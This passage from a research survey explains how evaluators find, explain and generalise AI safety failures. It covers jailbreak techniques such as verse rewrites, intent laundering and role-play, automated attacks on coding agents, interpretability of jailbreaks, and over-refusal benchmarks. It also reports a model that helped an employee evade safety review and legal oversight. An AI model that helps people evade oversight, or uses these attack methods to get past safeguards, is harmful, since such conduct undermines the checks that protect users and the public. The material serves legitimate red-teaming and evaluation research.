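Each investigation produces measured rates and a written explanation of them. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the rates as ground truth, because even an explanation the judge approved may leave out an important cause.

In the investigation of Gemma's error, for example, one hypothesis was that Gemma avoided pointing out a bug because it was trying to be helpful. When the investigator explicitly asked it to look for bugs, Gemma still made the error 43% of the time, down from 87%, and the investigator recorded the hypothesis as refuted. The experiment does show that reluctance to mention bugs isn't the main cause, but a reader who saw only the word "refuted" could easily think the request made no difference.

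When the researchers needed reliable labels, they turned the experiments into claims about specific edits. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. They discarded the cases in between. With 30 replies to each version of the query, chance would almost never produce a 50-point change.

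To check the edits, an agent repeated each one from a description of its purpose, such as "remove this character from the story", without copying the exact wording. About 10% of the claims didn't hold up, and roughly another 10% involved edits that had changed more than one thing. The investigator was a strong model instructed to run careful experiments, so a person editing a seed by hand should expect to make similar mistakes.

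Most of the behaviours that CHIVE found weren't safety failures. Karvonen and colleagues describe the majority as fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an unusual choice in a short story. One exception was a model that helped an employee avoid safety review and legal oversight, which the investigation traced to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". As with the ban on warnings, an instruction about style changed what the model would do.

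The method could work less well on jailbreaks. The screening step excludes behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of replies, which would rule out many unsafe seeds. The researchers also removed between a third and two thirds of their claims because the proposed mechanism was too vague. An evaluator with only one unsafe example has to work with it even if its cause is hard to state precisely.

The investigation step does not depend on how harmful the behaviour is, and the researchers say that users can direct the screening step at any class of behaviour. A full investigation costs one or two dollars in fees for the investigating models, excluding the cost of running the target. An evaluator who already has a seed has largely completed the first two steps.

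### Fixing the hypothesis before the test

CHIVE's investigator writes its final explanation after seeing the results. *Agent Hacks Agents*, an automated system, is stricter about order, because one program commits to a hypothesis before another writes the attack. It targets AI agents that edit files and run commands.

Each hypothesis states why an attack should succeed, what condition makes that possible, and what evidence would refute it. After the attack, a third program compares the record of the agent's actions with the hypothesis and labels the result confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. A hypothesis is confirmed only if the attack succeeds and the agent fails in the way the hypothesis described. This prevents the common mistake of counting an attack that succeeded for an unknown reason as support for a favourite theory.

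A hypothesis has to pass three conditions before the system keeps it for later use:

- It has at least three confirmations.
- Its smoothed confirmation rate is at least 0.6.
- At least one of its confirmations came from an attack that really caused the harmful outcome.

The smoothed rate is (c + 1) / (n + 2), where c is the number of confirmations and n is the number of conclusive tests. The formula adds one imaginary confirmation and one imaginary falsification, so a short run of confirmations doesn't look like certainty.

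| Confirmations | Smoothed rate | Meets the 0.6 threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 4/5 = 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 of 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 of 5 | 4/7 = 0.57 | No |

If a hypothesis has been confirmed in three out of five tests, one more confirmation would raise its score to 5/8, or about 0.63, and the system would keep it.

The rule is fairly lenient. A hypothesis that correctly describes only half of the cases has a 31% chance of getting at least three confirmations in its first four tests. Inconclusive results don't count, so a weak hypothesis could also survive if the program that assigns the labels marks failed tests as inconclusive.

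Repeated confirmation also can't replace a comparison. Three new verses that all include the ban could seem to confirm the verse hypothesis, even though the results would fit its rivals equally well. A well-chosen refuting condition would prevent this by requiring a test of verse without the ban.

### Whether tested explanations work on new cases

The system was designed to find explanations that would still be useful on tasks it hadn't seen. The researchers fixed the set of surviving hypotheses and used them to write one attack for each new task, with no retries or feedback. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, averaged over 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. Five rival methods keep successful attacks, strategies or attack-writing programs instead of tested explanations, and the best of them reached 32.8%.

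Some of that lead probably has other causes. The rival methods mostly used Qwen-3.7-Max to generate attacks during the search, while the new system used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. When the researchers reran their system with the Qwen model against one target, it tied with the best rival on one benchmark and led by about 11 points on another and 1 point on the third. The lead is also smaller against the attacks published with the three benchmarks. Replayed unchanged, those attacks succeeded about 37% of the time on average, more often than any of the five rivals.

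The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. One part is a critic, a program that reviews the accumulated hypotheses after every ten attacks and looks for weak reasoning, gaps and attacks that exploit the scoring. In one of the 18 combinations, removing the critic lowered the success rate during the search only slightly, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but lowered the success rate on new tasks from 75.56% to 57.78%.

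An evaluator who looked only at the search would have thought the critic useless. However, this drop was the largest of the 18. The average was about 6 points, and in three combinations the system did slightly better without the critic.

The comparison with the stated hypothesis mattered more consistently. When the researchers removed it, so that any successful attack could count as support for a hypothesis, success on new tasks fell in every combination, by 13.36 points on average. Keeping a hypothesis after its first success, without waiting for more confirmations, lowered success by only about 4 points. This suggests that checking why an attack worked contributes more than repeating it, at least for agents of this kind.

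### Looking for the cause inside the model

Editing the query tests a hypothesis using only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the activations revealed why the model failed, an evaluator might need fewer experiments.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this using the results of their edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the record of a conversation and a description of one edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 points. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

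- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in a few sentences.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a set of features, each with a short label.

None of the tools improved the predictions. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. With Gemma as the target, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and two of them made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions considerably worse.

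The tools usually detected both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never connected the two. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

The extra information was sometimes misleading. In one conversation, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so Opus inferred that Gemma had chosen the channel for its fame and wrongly predicted that the edit would have no effect.

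The researchers caution that their test is a stand-in for harder problems where no clean edit exists, such as finding out whether a model secretly suspected that it was being tested. In their test, anyone who can send prompts to the model can simply run the edit. They also note that more sophisticated behaviour may leave clearer traces in the activations than a coding mistake does, and that the tools were allowed only to read activations, not to change them. In the accompanying summary, they advise treating causal claims based on these tools as "suggestive evidence" for now.

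A model's own written reasoning has a similar weakness. In one of CHIVE's cases, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role, called the observer. Some of the training questions came from edits made with CHIVE's method. On tests of whether the model had lied, flattered the user or otherwise misbehaved, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the conversation and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

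Two larger models trained on the same data scored below 0.7, which suggests that the observer benefited from sharing the target's internals. Karvonen and colleagues had looked for such an advantage in their own training experiments and found none. But the tasks were different, and recognising that a model has lied is not the same as finding the words in the query that led it to lie.

### Changing activations to restore a refusal

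Reading activations can only suggest a cause, but researchers can test it by changing the activations. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, a method that does this for individual jailbreaks. Given a harmful request that the model refuses and a reworded version that it answers, LOCA searches for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse the reworded version too.

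LOCA first pairs each token (a word or part of one) in the jailbreak with a token in the original request. It then estimates which single change would bring the model's next-word predictions closest to those that led to the refusal. Each change replaces the value of one feature at one token with a value from the original request. After making the change, LOCA recalculates all its estimates, because one change can alter the effect of another, and repeats the process. The fourth cell in the medicine test matters for the same reason.

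On Llama-3.1-8B, it took about six changes on average to restore a refusal, while two earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes. This is causal evidence because the researchers altered the supposed cause and the behaviour changed.

It has two main limitations. Kumar and Ahuja usually counted a refusal as restored when the model's first token matched that of the original refusal, which doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply was a refusal. They also found some features hard to interpret. In one case, the change that finally restored the refusal strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and they think they probably misunderstood that feature.

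Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tested a cruder intervention without success. They tried 30 adversarial prompts on Llama-2-7B, an older model, and counted four as successful. For each of the four, they switched off the three features whose activity had increased most compared with a harmless prompt. The model still didn't refuse in any of the four cases. They nevertheless write in their abstract that targeted interventions made the model more robust.

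Four cases are a very small sample, since an intervention that worked half the time would still fail in all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also chose features by how active they were, which may not match how much they influenced the reply. The three features they switched off accounted for only about 15% of the new activity.

Their more positive finding is also fragile. Among the 30 prompts, successful attacks tended to change the paths by which features influenced one another. But when the researchers applied the same measure to 500 new pairs of prompts on unrelated topics, it was zero for every pair, because the two prompts shared no paths to compare.

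The two studies are compatible. LOCA chooses each change by its estimated effect on the output and updates that estimate as it goes, while Wagle and colleagues switched off the most active features all at once. We would expect their results to differ in this way if a jailbreak's effect is spread over many features and the most active ones aren't always the most important.

Neither method fits the medicine verse well. Both look for a return to refusal, but the model should answer this question, and whether its reply is safe depends on the advice. Both also require access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators don't have. Even a correct internal explanation would have to be translated back into words before anyone could use it to write new queries. If LOCA showed that the verse had weakened a feature associated with medical danger, the evaluator would still have to remove the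 ban and the rhyme separately to find out which was responsible.

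## Varying the structure and the topic of the query

After the controlled edits, the only remaining explanation for the medicine verse is that the ban on warnings leads the model to approve something dangerous. But every edit kept the same two medicines, so a developer still doesn't know whether the ban causes similar failures in questions about bleach or household wiring. To find out, the evaluator needs new queries, and the hypothesis being tested determines what they should share with the seed.

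The ban is part of the query's form because it tells the model how to reply. If the form caused the failure, the evaluator should keep it and change the request. If the topic caused it, for example because the model had wrong information about these two medicines, the evaluator should keep the topic and change the wording.

Varying the wrong part of the query produces a large family that reveals little. Twenty versions of the medicine question in different registers, all with the ban, would show only that the ban works across those registers. If the model were instead misinformed about the two medicines and the developer varied the topic, it might answer questions about cleaning products well, and the developer might dismiss the original failure as a one-off.

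### Structural variation

Structural variation works best as a rule the evaluator can apply to any query, such as "put the request in verse" or "make it more formal". The evaluator usually applies the rule to queries already labeled with how the model should respond. The label stays correct as long as the rewrite preserves the request, since a model that should refuse a request in prose should also refuse it in verse.

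*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one standard procedure to rewrite as verse all 1,200 English prompts in a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Each rewrite had to keep the original task and category of harm, and the researchers checked the category afterwards. They allowed one attempt per prompt, with no tailoring, so the results measure the effect of verse and don't also reflect persistence in revising each poem until it worked.

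A rewriting rule can also make a query so strange that the model no longer understands it, which would lower the failure rate for a reason unrelated to safety. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) addresses this by measuring both safety and ordinary usefulness on transformed text. Across four models, safety failures rose substantially, while scores on three tests of usefulness changed by at most four percentage points. The models evidently understood the transformed text well enough to do ordinary work, but their safe behavior carried over less well.

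### Topical variation

Some topical variations should stay within the original subject, such as questions about other pairs of medicines, to check whether the failure is specific to one pair. Others should cover neighbouring subjects, such as cleaning products. The evaluator can keep trying more distant subjects until the failures stop.

Labels don't carry over when the topic changes, so someone has to establish that each new combination is dangerous and what a safe answer would contain. Varying the topic therefore takes more expert time per query than varying the structure, where the main task is to check that the request hasn't changed.

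Suppose the evaluator writes 40 questions in ordinary prose on each of four topics. Every question is about a real danger and includes an instruction not to give warnings. The model replies to each question once. These counts, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| Topic | Harmful replies | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining medicines | 20 of 40 | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31% to 60% |
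| Home electrical repair | 16 of 40 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Storing food | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |

The first three rates could easily be the same, since the 10-point difference between medicines and electrical repair has a margin of error of about 22 points. The rate for food storage is clearly lower.

These counts alone don't show that the ban caused the failures in the new topics, because the model might know little about wiring. The evaluator should therefore send the same 160 questions with a harmless instruction in place of the ban. If no topic then produces more than four harmful replies out of 40, the ban would account for most of the failures in three of the topics.

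The evaluator can now describe the category better as requests for advice about a physical hazard that forbid warnings. This description leaves out medicines and verse because neither was necessary for the failure. It is also narrower than the earlier "questions about dangers that ban warnings", which would have included bad investments, a topic the evaluator hasn't tested.

Food storage fits the new description, yet the model almost always gave sound advice. The model may know more about food safety, or many food questions may have a safe answer that isn't a warning. A model can tell someone to eat leftovers within two days without mentioning danger, but it is harder to give safe advice about mixing two cleaning products without saying "don't". The food questions may also have been less dangerous than the rest, or the judge may have been more lenient about them.

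Adding "except food" to the description would fit the data without explaining it. A better next step would be to write food questions whose only safe answer is "don't eat it". If the model fails on about half of them, the relevant category is questions that should be answered with a warning, and the description may not need to mention physical hazards.

The evaluator drew only one reply per question, which adds another uncertainty to the table. Twenty failures on the medicine questions could mean that half of the questions always fail or that all of them fail half the time. Drawing one reply to each of many questions estimates a topic's average failure rate efficiently, but the evaluator needs several replies to the same question to tell whether it belongs to the failure region.

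### Crossing form with topic

The 160 questions and their controls form a small grid, with four topics and two forms. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) also uses a grid, with categories of harm on one axis and styles of attack on the other. The same style can work across many categories, and a model can fail under many styles within a single category. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) crosses 12 categories of harm with 10 styles to make 120 cells.

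The simpler alternative is to ask a generator for variations on the seed. But the generator will then change form and topic together, in uncontrolled amounts, and the evaluator won't know which change mattered. If it never writes about electrical repair, its output won't show the omission. Human testers can leave similar gaps. *STAR* (2024) points out that people exploring freely tend to concentrate on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that adding more attacks won't necessarily cover the rest.

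In a grid of forms and topics, failures on most topics in one form suggest that the form is responsible. If the model fails on one topic in most forms, it may lack knowledge of that topic or handle it badly. A single failing cell suggests an interaction, like the one between the names "max" and "min" in Gemma's coding error.

A cell may be empty because the generator refused to write the queries or because the combination makes no sense, so an empty cell gives no information about the target model. The evaluator should report such cells as untested, because a chart that colours them the same as safe cells will make the model look better than it is.

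A cell with queries but no failures is weak evidence of safety. After 40 queries without a failure, a true failure rate of about 7% is still plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that finding no risks in red teaming doesn't show that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

### Paired prompts in the MLCommons benchmark

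Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, use a paired design to separate the effect of form from the effect of the request. They chose 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and sent each one to eight open models as written. They then sent transformed versions of the same prompts to the same models, and judged all the replies by the same standard. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

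Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain prompts − share of safe replies to transformed prompts

Overall, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on the original prompts to 18.65% on the transformed ones. It rose by an average of about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but fell for three of the five larger ones.

The rate of unsafe replies depended heavily on the form of the query. Role-play and templates produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and structured wrappers 32.8%. Encodings, direct instructions to override the rules, and small changes to the text each did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

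The benchmark also shows how misleading a plain prompt can be as a guide to its neighbours:

| Hazard | Plain prompts | Transformed prompts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

With plain prompts, the models looked more than ten times safer on violent crimes than on sexual content, but this difference almost disappeared with transformed prompts. The plain-prompt rates are based on few replies. Giving 24 prompts to eight models produces 192 replies per hazard, so the 1.56% rate for violent crimes represents three unsafe replies.

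A low or negative gap has several possible explanations. The model may be robust, or it may not have understood the transformed prompt. It may have refused because it recognised the style of a jailbreak, in which case it might also refuse a harmless request in that style. The judge may also have failed to decode an unusual reply. Maple and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right. For a single family, the evaluator can check some of these explanations by sending a harmless request in the same form. A sensible answer would show that the model understands the form and doesn't automatically refuse it.

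The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. On replies that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because flagging 37.9% of all safe replies would push the overall rate well above the 11% reported at the low end. The labelled replies must have been harder to judge than most. If the judge wrongly flags safe replies more often on transformed prompts than on plain ones, its errors account for part of the measured gap.

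The design has other limits for someone studying a particular failure. The researchers chose the version of each attack that had worked best in trials, so the rates are for strong examples of each form. They publish results by hazard and by form but not for each combination, so readers can't see whether a form is unusually effective on a particular hazard.

They also exclude specialised advice, the category that would contain the medicine verse. The standard they use permits detailed medical advice if the reply carries a disclaimer, and they reason that someone who uses a jailbreak will ignore disclaimers. That makes sense for a determined attacker, but less so for an ordinary user who asks for no warnings and believes the answer.

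### Safe at the seed, unsafe nearby

The MLCommons benchmark and the medicine example both deliberately change the form of a query. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether models fail on plain, natural questions that are merely related to a harmful one. Its seeds were 100 openly harmful requests from a public benchmark. Many of these seeds, unlike the medicine verse, got safe replies, so the study looked for failures near queries that the model handled correctly.

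The researchers generated about 1,000 questions for each seed. The generator worked from text about the same subject and not from the seed's wording, and it had no instruction to evade safety measures. As a baseline, they also had a model write about 1,000 paraphrases of each seed. The table gives results for four of the six models they tested at a temperature of zero:

| Model | Seeds with an unsafe reply | Seeds with at least one unsafe reply among 1,000 related questions | Seeds with at least ten | Average unsafe replies per 1,000 |
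|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 68% | 36 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 91% | 50% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 89% | 68% | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29% | 99% | 89% | 123 |

GPT-4o refused every seed but gave an unsafe reply to at least one related question for 89 of the 100. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each seed was tried once, against 1,000 attempts at related questions. But when the researchers sent each seed to GPT-4o 100 times at a higher temperature, only 3% produced an unsafe reply, so repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the newer models may have been trained on the benchmark's prompts.

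The 89% figure is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, another language model. If the judge wrongly flagged just 0.2% of safe replies, about 86% of seeds would show at least one apparent failure in 1,000 even if the target model never failed. That error rate would almost never produce ten apparent failures, so the 68% figure is better evidence. However, a false-alarm rate of 1% could produce ten quite often. In a stricter test at a temperature of one, the researchers counted a question only if at least three of four replies were unsafe. GPT-4 still failed on at least one related question for 82% of seeds, compared with 41% for paraphrases.

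Paraphrases were more effective on weaker models. GPT-3.5 gave an average of 264 unsafe replies per 1,000 paraphrases, about twice as many as for the related questions. A model that fails on the seed will often fail on close copies. Once it has learned to refuse the seed, it may refuse those copies too but still fail on less similar queries, so an evaluator who has just fixed a model's response to a seed should test more than paraphrases.

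A student or journalist might reasonably ask some of the questions that the researchers list as successes. A harmful reply to such a question may still be a failure, but not necessarily the one that the seed represented.

Later work suggests that alarming vocabulary explains part of the difference between seeds and their neighbours. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, removed openly alarming wording from requests in standard safety datasets while trying to preserve their intent and details. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on one dataset and from 10.55% to 79.10% on another. The models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the problem also affects newer systems than those in the 2025 study. But the method can change a request's setting as well as its vocabulary, and the averages don't separate the two effects.

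### How many queries, and from which generator

The number of queries depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. When the failure rate is near 50%, 40 queries per cell give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and 100 give about 10. Finding rare failures takes more queries. If every related question had GPT-4o's average failure rate of 3.6%, the evaluator would need about 82 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The failure count varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation (43) larger than the average (36), so the number of questions needed also varies a lot by seed.

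Finding a successful attack for each cell of a grid is quicker than measuring each cell's failure rate. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, combines nine categories of risk with 12 strategies. Its first 500 successful attacks covered more than 95 of the 108 combinations in one setting and more than 65 in another. That coverage is broad, but 500 successes across 108 cells average fewer than five per cell. Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the attempts that didn't work.

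Using more than one generator helps separate the target model's weaknesses from the generator's tendencies. The choice of generator mattered a lot for MultiMon's "homonyms" category, but it mattered much less when Addepalli and colleagues replaced their generators with Gemini models. The average number of failures per 1,000 questions on Gemma2-9B stayed at about 19, although the share of seeds with at least ten failures fell from 50% to between 37% and 39%. A second generator is most useful in cells where the first found no failures.

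Generators have safety training too, and may refuse to write harmful queries. Yu and colleagues found that an ordinary model refused too many harmful seeds, so they trained it on examples before using it as a generator. A generator will probably refuse most often on the most dangerous topics, which would leave those cells of the grid empty or fill them with mild queries. The evaluator should record refusals by cell and remove any that the program has saved as queries by mistake. This should be a minor problem for the medicine family, because asking whether two products are safe to mix is legitimate.

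### Near-duplicates and collapse

Forty queries provide less evidence than they appear to if 30 of them reword the same question. Golchin and Wetter found this problem in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of its entries had a near-duplicate in the set. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

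Programs usually detect duplicates by converting each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how similar the lists are. The right embedding depends on which kind of variation the evaluator wants. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared sets of prompts that used one template for many harmful topics with sets that used many templates for one topic. A general sentence embedding gave diversity scores of 0.21 to 0.27 for the many-topic sets and 0.26 to 0.50 for the single-topic sets, so it mostly measured changes in wording. An embedding from a guardrail model scored the many-topic sets higher, at 0.11 to 0.15, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for the single-topic sets. A second guardrail model's embedding hardly separated the two kinds, so the evaluator should test the measure on known examples before relying on it.

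A generator that learns from its own successes tends to produce less varied queries. In the worst case it settles on a single style or subject, as when Perez and colleagues' generator kept using the word "invisible". Ding and colleagues found that one system wrote mostly about hackers and another mostly about assassins, even though both varied their wording.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a generator against a target model that was also learning, and rewarded the generator only for successful attacks. After 24 updates, the attacks it wrote for any one request retained 61% to 63% of their original spread across three runs, while its success rate against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

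In two of the runs, the spread first increased, to as much as 1.66 times its starting value, so an early check would have missed the later narrowing. The experiment shows that narrowing and success can occur together, but without a comparison run using a different reward, it doesn't show that the reward alone caused the narrowing. It also measured diversity on only 26 requests. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the trained generators were slightly less diverse than an untrained one, but among the trained generators, those with more successes were also more diverse.

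To remedy this, Yu and colleagues rewarded their generator for filling neglected cells in the grid. Near the end of training, its attacks occupied 88% of the 120 cells, compared with 46% for an earlier method without such a reward. Balance improved much less. The entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacks were spread, was equivalent to about 32 equally used cells for the new method and 29 for the old one, so many of the newly filled cells must have contained only a few attacks. The labels weren't strictly comparable, because the new generator declared its own category and style, while the researchers labelled the older method's attacks afterwards.

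The new generator's attacks were more varied but still effective. Against four models it hadn't trained on, it succeeded 67.7% of the time on average. After training, the older method's generator succeeded only 14.3% of the time, compared with 33.5% for an untrained generator. The two methods differed in more than the reward, but the result suggests that a generator that narrows its attacks to beat one target can become less effective against others.

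Wei and colleagues set minimum levels for both diversity and category coverage. They report that the diversity minimum kept queries from collapsing onto templates and the coverage minimum prevented gaps between categories. But their coverage measure counts a category as soon as one query in it succeeds, so it doesn't separate a category with one lucky success from one with many. For a family built from one seed, a fixed quota per category is simpler. The evaluator asks for 40 medicine questions and 40 electrical ones, removes duplicates within each set, and asks for replacements.

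### Drift from the original request

Varying a query can also remove the risk it was meant to test. "Can I take these two together?" might become "What are these two medicines for?", which is harmless to answer without warnings. If the generator weakens many queries in this way, the measured failure rate will fall and the evaluator may reject a correct hypothesis. The generator can also make a query too openly harmful, by adding a purpose that the seed never had and that causes the model to refuse.

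The poetry experiment checked that a rewritten query stayed in the same category of harm, which catches only large changes. Both versions of the medicine question would pass this check because both are about medicines. *AgentBoundary* has a stricter procedure for disguising a harmful task as a routine one. The generator may change the framing and the apparent motive, but it must keep the target, the key intermediate step, the final action and the real-world consequence. It must also list anything it dropped, and that list must be empty.

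For structural variations on the medicine question, the equivalent list would contain the same two medicines, the question of whether to combine them, and the ban on warnings. For topical variations, it would contain a real danger, a request for advice about it, and the same ban. A separate model or a person should compare each new query with the list, because a generator that overlooks a detail while rewriting may overlook it again while checking. The checker shouldn't see whether the target model failed on the query.

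## Writing matched benign queries and checking the labels

A guardrail that blocked every query that forbids warnings would stop all the harmful hazard questions the evaluator has written so far. The attack success rate would fall to zero, and a developer who looked only at the harmful queries would think the repair had worked. But the guardrail would also block someone who wants a soup recipe without the usual safety notes. The benign queries in the family expose this mistake by testing whether a model or guardrail detects the harm or only the wording that came with it.

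In the medicine example, the model should answer both the adversarial and the benign queries, but it can do exactly what the user asks and still give sound advice only when the query is benign.

### Three kinds of match

An evaluator can match a benign query to the medicine verse in three ways:

| Kind of match | Example | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Same form, ordinary request | A rhyming request for a soup recipe, with no warnings | The verse and the ban |
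| Same topic, legitimate request | A plain question about why the two medicines don't mix | The names of the medicines and the subject |
| Minimal edit | The same verse and ban, about two medicines that are safe together | Everything except the danger |

Suppose a guardrail has learned to block any query that both mentions medicines and bans warnings. It allows the soup recipe, which doesn't mention medicines, and the plain question, which doesn't ban warnings. Only the minimal edit exposes the mistake, because it does both and is blocked despite being benign.

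But the minimal edit can't show which feature triggers the guardrail, because it keeps nearly all of them. The trigger is probably the form if the guardrail also blocks the soup recipe, and probably the topic if it also blocks the plain question. An evaluator needs all three kinds of benign query, but can reuse one set of recipes and plain questions for many harmful queries.

A repaired model can also answer the minimal edit incorrectly without refusing, by telling the user that the safe pair is dangerous. The evaluator should count these false warnings separately from over-refusals.

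### Contrast sets

Linguists use minimal pairs, two words that differ by a single sound and have different meanings, to show that the sound matters in a language. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the idea to whole test sets. They were concerned that test sets often have gaps that let a model score well with a crude rule. In one popular collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can use those words as a clue that the second sentence doesn't follow, without understanding either sentence.

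An expert builds a contrast set by making small edits to a test example so that the correct answer changes. Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets and measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. On film reviews, a model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, with a consistency of 77.8%. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39.0%.

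The edits might simply have made the questions harder, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets. On the film reviews, they scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, less than half the model's drop on the same dataset.

A minimal edit changes how the model should treat the query, so a model that behaves as before has made an error. Structural variation tests the opposite ability, which is to keep behaving the same way when only the query's structure changes.

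Gardner and colleagues advise experts not to look at a model's responses while writing the edits, because the set would reflect that model's quirks. They also point out that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but can't confirm that it has none, since nobody can label every example close to the original.

### Over-refusal tests, then and now

*XSTest* (2023) is an early test of whether models refuse safe requests that look unsafe. Several leading models of the time often refused them. The researchers blamed "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to particular words. One version of Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon, while another called the question meaningless and refused to answer.

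Current models have nearly solved XSTest. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six commercial models in August 2026. The models wrote refusals to between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, but to between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts from FalseReject, a newer collection of benign prompts designed to provoke refusals. Evaluators therefore need harder benign queries to detect the over-refusal that remains. Some of the FalseReject refusals may also be reasonable responses to mislabelled prompts.

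These figures cover only refusals that the model wrote. Some providers also run a classifier that stops a request before or during the reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, another collection of difficult benign prompts, Claude Opus 5 wrote refusals to 6.2%, the lowest share of the six models, but the provider's classifier blocked another 17.4%. In total, 23.6% of the prompts went unanswered, the third-highest share. An evaluator whose target is the model plus its classifier should count both but record them separately, because they need different fixes.

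Over-refusal on everyday requests is much rarer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the open-weight model Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, while two similar models refused 2.7% and 4.3%. The developers don't expect a rate of zero, because some of the prompts may be harmful under one policy or another. Beam was less willing to answer harmless requests on safety-related subjects, but this hardly shows in the figure for ordinary traffic. A random sample of real queries therefore can't replace matched ones, though it shows how much a guardrail would inconvenience most users.

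### How researchers build the pairs

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions, one harmful and one harmless, around the same verb, such as disposing of evidence after a crime and disposing of recycling. They then selected 100 pairs so that the harmful and harmless questions had similar lengths, averaging 14.0 and 13.8 tokens respectively. Llama-2-chat already refused all the harmful questions, so adding a standard safety instruction could not improve its results on them, but it raised the share of harmless questions the model refused from 4% to 21%.

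Some of the "harmless" questions could be read as harmful, so the researchers discarded every pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, then checked the rest by hand. That suited their purpose, which was to study how models represent clear cases internally. In an over-refusal test, however, this filter would also remove benign questions that GPT-3.5 refused by mistake, which are the ones the test most needs. An evaluator should instead have a person review each refused question and decide whether its label is right.

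A benign query matches the vocabulary of an unsafe one more closely if it keeps the topic and changes the request. In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a harmless question on the same topic as each of 550 harmful questions. They also tried using general instructions as the harmless examples, and noted that these could differ from the harmful questions in both topic and style.

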